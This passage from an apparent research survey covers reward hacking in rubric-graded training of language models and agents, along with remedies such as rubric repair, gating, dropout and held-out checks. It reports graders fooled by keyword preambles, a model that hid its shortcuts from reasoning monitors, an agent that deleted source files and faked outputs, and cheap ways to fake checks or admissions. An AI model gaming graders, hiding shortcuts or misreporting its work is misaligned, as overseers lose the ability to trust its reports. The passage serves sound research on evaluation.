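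The team responded by giving executable checks a tenth of the weight in the reward, requiring exact matches for predictable content, and showing the grader only the final prediction. The paper doesn't report how often this behaviour occurred, and it was the simulator that learned it, not an agent. But developers can train agents in such a simulator, and an agent that sees "all fields correctly populated" after a faulty command has no reason to look for a mistake.

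*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which an automatic optimizer rewrote agents' instructions to raise their grades. The grader gave extra weight to certain keywords in the agents' explanations, so the optimizer rewrote the instructions to make every explanation begin with a standard preamble full of those words. Only the prompt changed, not the model, so this wasn't reinforcement learning, but repeatedly selecting for higher grades had a similar result.

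The grader was also much less reliable than the first test suggested. It matched human labels in 80% of cases on the 15 code directories its developers had used to tune it, but in only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

Empty assurances don't work on every grader. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which fixed, persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons against a GPT-4 model's answers, though more structured attacks did better. A developer can test whether a particular grader is vulnerable by adding a false claim of success to some failed runs and checking whether their scores rise.

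### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Process criteria can become targets in the same way. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as copying an expected result into the code instead of calculating it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

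Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. It was a small training run, and no production model came out of it. Google measured three things:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
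| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. If the signs in the model's solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 it took at the start, it took 126 by the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. It still mentioned nearly two thirds of them, so reading the reasoning remained useful for finding individual cases, but was much less useful for judging whether the training had worked.

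In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, shortcut-related words stayed about as common throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, although one comparison between small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Rewarding visible planning, checking and admission

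The penalty taught the model to hide something bad. A criterion that rewards a visible behaviour could teach an agent to display something good without doing it. None of these experiments trained an agent on criteria for planning, checking or admitting errors, so this is an inference. But it is easy to see how an agent could satisfy such criteria cheaply:

| Criterion | Cheap way to satisfy it |
|---|---|
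| Writes a plan before acting | Writes a standard plan, then ignores it |
| Checks its work before finishing | Runs a test that can't fail |
| Admits its errors | Confesses to a typing slip but not to invented figures |

Rewarding checks is a particular concern because agents already check nearly all their first solutions and still miss many of the errors. A criterion for running a check would mostly reward what they already do, and training on it could add more weak checks. An agent may also collect these easy points while neglecting a critical criterion that is harder to meet. Rewarding recovery creates a worse incentive, since a bonus for fixing mistakes can reward an agent for making them.

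If a grader looks only for a heading that says "Plan", an agent can pretend to plan with almost no effort. Pretending takes more effort when the grader compares the plan with the actions that follow, or checks whether a test could have failed. At some point, it becomes easier for the agent to plan or test properly.

Admission is harder to reward because admitting an error helps the grader find it. Let *L* be the points an agent loses if the grader finds an error, *d* the chance that the grader finds one the agent has not admitted, and *b* the bonus for admitting it. Hiding the error costs *d* × *L* points on average, and admitting it costs *L* − *b*. Admission therefore earns the higher score only if:

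*b* > (1 − *d*) × *L*

Suppose a rubric deducts 4 points for each invented figure and the grader notices 30% of them. The bonus for admitting an invented figure then has to exceed 2.8 points, so with a one-point criterion for honesty the agent would still score higher on average by saying nothing. If the grader notices 90%, any bonus above 0.4 points is enough. The bonus also has to be smaller than the deduction, or an agent could gain by making errors and admitting them.

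Agents can admit problems in their reasoning even when nothing rewards them for it. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent, trained by reinforcement learning, that had to extract data from invoices. It accidentally deleted the original documents, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. In its reasoning, the agent acknowledged that it couldn't complete the task perfectly without the originals, and guessed that the evaluation would check only the final state. The run scored zero. The agent's reasoning let the researchers see what had gone wrong and why. Penalising such admissions might have removed that evidence without preventing the deletion.

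Reasoning can mislead even when nobody has penalised it. *why do models task game*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes how DeepSeek v4 Pro convinced itself that it might have succeeded at a task by making rough calculations that favoured that conclusion. When models misrepresented their work, their reasoning often showed no plan to deceive. Rewarding an agent for admitting errors does little in such cases because the agent doesn't believe it has made one, so the grader has to find the error in the work itself.

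## Ways to reduce the distortion

Developers can repair a rubric before training, change how the criteria combine into a score, change what earns credit during training, or test the trained model on criteria not used in training. Like the experiments on reward hacking, most tests of these remedies used single written answers rather than long tasks with tools.

### Attacking the rubric before training

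Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for faults in a rubric by trying to cheat it. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats four steps:

1. A model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but still fail the user. The grader confirms that it gets full marks.
2. The same model, in a separate request without the rubric, checks that the fault is real and seriously harms the answer.
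3. The model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The grader scores the flawed answer again. The revision stands only if the answer now loses marks and a final review finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric adds the missing check. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

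The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the model's attack only described possible faults instead of producing an actual answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%.

Training on the repaired rubrics also helped, though unevenly. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with a reference model's, Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training on the unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% after training on the repaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, the repaired rubrics beat the unrepaired ones by only 0.7 points. The researchers didn't track whether the models exploited the rubrics less as training went on, so these results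 are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

The repairs take several rounds of model calls for each question, but they are done only once, before training. A more serious limitation is that the same model attacks the rubric, confirms the faults and repairs them, so any fault it can't recognise will survive. To attack a rubric for agents, the model would also have to produce a whole flawed deliverable, such as a polished workbook full of typed numbers instead of formulas.

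### When easy criteria pay for a critical one

Even with well-written criteria, a weighted average lets a model make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric for advice about a feverish newborn gives weight 5 to telling the parent to get emergency care and weight 2 to each of four easier criteria. An answer that meets all four easier criteria but never mentions emergency care scores 0.62 (8/13), while one that only tells the parent to get emergency care scores 0.38 (5/13).

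In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on such a score, using medical questions. The model's coverage score, based on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Those criteria resemble the ones used in training. Its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. That score uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

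The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming an extra checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

One remedy, the protocol-level rubric, sorts 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the work, such as ruling out dangerous causes and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

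For the newborn, one group might contain the emergency advice and two easy criteria, naming the danger sign and saying what to watch for on the way. The other might contain two easy criteria about home care. The table compares this grouping with a gate on the emergency advice:

| Answer | Weighted average | Protocol groups | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits only the emergency advice | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0 |
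| Omits only the danger sign | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Gives only the emergency advice | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |

The gate gives the most sensible scores here, but only because the rubric's writer knew which criterion was critical. Grouping doesn't require that knowledge, but missing the danger sign lowers the score as much as missing the emergency advice. In practice, graders read a rewritten description of each group and give one verdict, so they have some room for judgment.

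The researchers then trained the same model with other rewards:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted average | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted average, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted average, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
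| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Tripling the critical weights or shortening the answers barely helped. In medicine, a single overall rating, which also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, did as well as the protocol-level rubric. The benefit there therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, and all-or-nothing groups may not be necessary. In science, the protocol-level rubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the overall rating and the grouped original criteria recovered at most 3.2.

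None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Answers can still earn points by satisfying one group of criteria after another, and the protocol-level version produced answers about three times as long as the untrained model's. Grouping also did slightly worse than the weighted average on a research benchmark where broad coverage is the goal. The criteria only have to be sorted once per question, but the researchers didn't measure what the grader cost to run during training.

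### What gates take away

A gate can remove the differences in reward that training depends on. The algorithm in most of these studies compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. In one experiment, merging a whole medical rubric into a single all-or-nothing verdict left about two thirds of the groups with the same reward for every attempt.

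*What Broke & Why* (2026) discusses agents that earn points for filling in a form without ever submitting it. A hard gate, which gives credit for the steps only after a successful submission, removes that incentive, but an agent that never submits gets zero every time. Even if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group will fail 92% of the time. At a 30% chance, that falls to 6%. The recommendation is to use a hard gate only once the agent sometimes succeeds.

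Gates also make grading errors matter more. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) notes that averaging over many criteria reduces the effect of independent errors. With ten equally weighted criteria, one wrong verdict changes the score by a tenth, but wrongly rejecting a gate criterion reduces the score to zero. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of met criteria, a rubric with three gates will fail 14% of the runs that should pass all three.

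*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate directly. During training, a model compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1 and adds a constraint if the highest-scoring answer has exploited the rubric. In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the model being trained wrote Python code.

When breaking one of these constraints reduced the whole reward to zero, the trained model scored 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, compared with 80.8 when the constraints were averaged in with the other criteria. Reducing the reward to zero also led to better results on the other two benchmarks.

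The gates helped only when the constraints were correct. People agreed with 99.1% of the model's decisions about exploitation when it had the reference answer, but only 67.1% when it didn't. Training without the reference lowered the InfoBench score to 77.4, below the 81.2 from ordinary rubric training. A gate therefore needs more testing than an ordinary criterion.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a softer gate for questions about images. An answer gets zero reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, but it can still earn a reward if it only partly meets one. Their models improved, but the method also changed several other things, so it's unclear how much the gate contributed.

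### Hiding criteria at random

Models can exploit a fixed rubric partly because the same shortcuts work at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves out some of the criteria each time the reward is calculated. It uses the same remaining criteria for all answers to a question, so the comparison between them stays fair. The grader still marks the full rubric in one request, so the method needs no extra grading requests.

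The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on separate medical and scientific benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger grader. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with about half the criteria left out:

| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, dropout | Science, full rubric | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
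| Best score from the stronger grader | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average score late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Criteria credited only by the training grader | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout, which leaves out some of the rubric's criteria, slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In both subjects, the best score without dropout was higher than the late average with it, so stopping at the right moment would have helped more than dropout did. But finding that moment required a grader that costs about 20 times as much. Leaving out 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical average to 27.7, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

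Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same behaviour and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole, and reported further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Most of these gains come from single training runs, and results varied between runs in the one setup that was repeated. For the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, ordinary dropout averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Group dropout scored higher than ordinary dropout in the later pair of runs but lower in the earlier pair. The science gain at 8 billion parameters is larger, but it also needs to be repeated.

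The stronger grader can also be wrong. If it were equally harsh on every answer, its scores would be too low, but they wouldn't fall while the training grader's scores rose. But if it is harsher on long or formulaic answers, its scores could fall because the style changed. The researchers found that answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports their view that quality declined.

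### Revising criteria as the model changes

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) study cases where a grader gives credit for something missing from the answer. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and a criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ by region, but still gets the credit. To measure how often this happens, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 credited answers and deleted whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

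One method gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so a criterion scored 0.9, 0 and 0.8 earns nothing. The method also revises the rubric after each stage of training.

It first moves weight towards the kinds of criteria that the model fails most often:

new weight = old weight × exp(*η* × (failure rate for this kind − average failure rate))

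If the step size *η* is 0.5 and the average failure rate is 40%, a kind of criterion that the model fails 60% of the time gains about 11% in weight. Limits on the weights stop an optional criterion from outweighing a required one.

The method then rewrites unclear criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a revision only if the new wording brings the grader's judgments closer to those of a reference panel on separate answers and a check confirms that the requirement has not changed.

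PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, provides a test that doesn't depend on a stronger grader:

| Model | Ordinary rubric training | Best other training algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

The evidence that changing the rubric helps is weaker than MetaRubric's headline figures suggest. MetaRubric beat ordinary training by up to 20.4 points, but it beat the best alternative by at most 1.8, and each setup was run only once. On HealthBench-Hard, graded by GPT-5.5, Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 with MetaRubric and 13.3 with another algorithm.

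Training on the final rubric from the start also helped little. A model trained this way scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model and 10.6 for ordinary training on the original rubric. Criteria that suit the mistakes a model makes late in training may guide it poorly at the beginning. A developer would have to repeat the revisions for each new model.

MetaRubric revised 45% of its HealthBench criteria during training, so scores from different stages are hard to compare, as they were for Gandhi and colleagues. In the experiments of Li, Song and colleagues, the training score dipped around steps 100 and 200, partly because questions the model had already seen came back in stricter versions. Developers who change the training rubric need a second rubric that stays fixed to measure progress.

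### Checks kept out of training

The frozen rubric is more informative if its criteria differ from those used in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the ordinary HealthBench score improved, and only the physicians' separate criteria revealed the damage. This is good evidence that held-out criteria can detect compensation, at least in medical answers.

Hidden criteria make a score harder to contest. If an agent loses points because its report has no section on risks, a developer who doesn't know about that criterion can't argue that the client never wanted one. An evaluator could publish the criteria after each comparison and write new ones for the next, but this would take more expert time.

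Using a grader from another model family also helped, because an evaluator who used only a grader related to the training grader would have underestimated the damage. Before training, the related grader passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. That share rose to nearly half after training with the weighted average. DeepSeek isn't a substitute for physicians, though. Its agreement with them was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly below the average physician's 0.65, and it did worst at judging whether answers to complex questions were suitable.

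The result of a comparison without any rubric, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, may depend heavily on the grader. The researchers asked two models to choose between answers from before and after training with the weighted average. These are the shares of decided comparisons in which each preferred the untrained model:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
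| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both graders rated the medical answers worse after training and the writing better. For science, one grader rated the answers better and the other rated them worse, so an expert would have to read them. Reporting only one grader's ratings would hide this disagreement.

For agents, developers could also record some process measures without rewarding them, such as how often the agent's final report contradicts the record of its actions, or how often it runs a test that could not have failed. None of the experiments above tested this. The closest evidence is Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning, which made shortcuts less visible but no less common.

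Leaving a measure out of the reward may not be enough to prevent distortion. A developer who trains twenty versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest contradicted reports is still selecting on that measure, and may pick a version that reports less. The developer could use one set of measures to choose the version and a separate set to check it afterwards.
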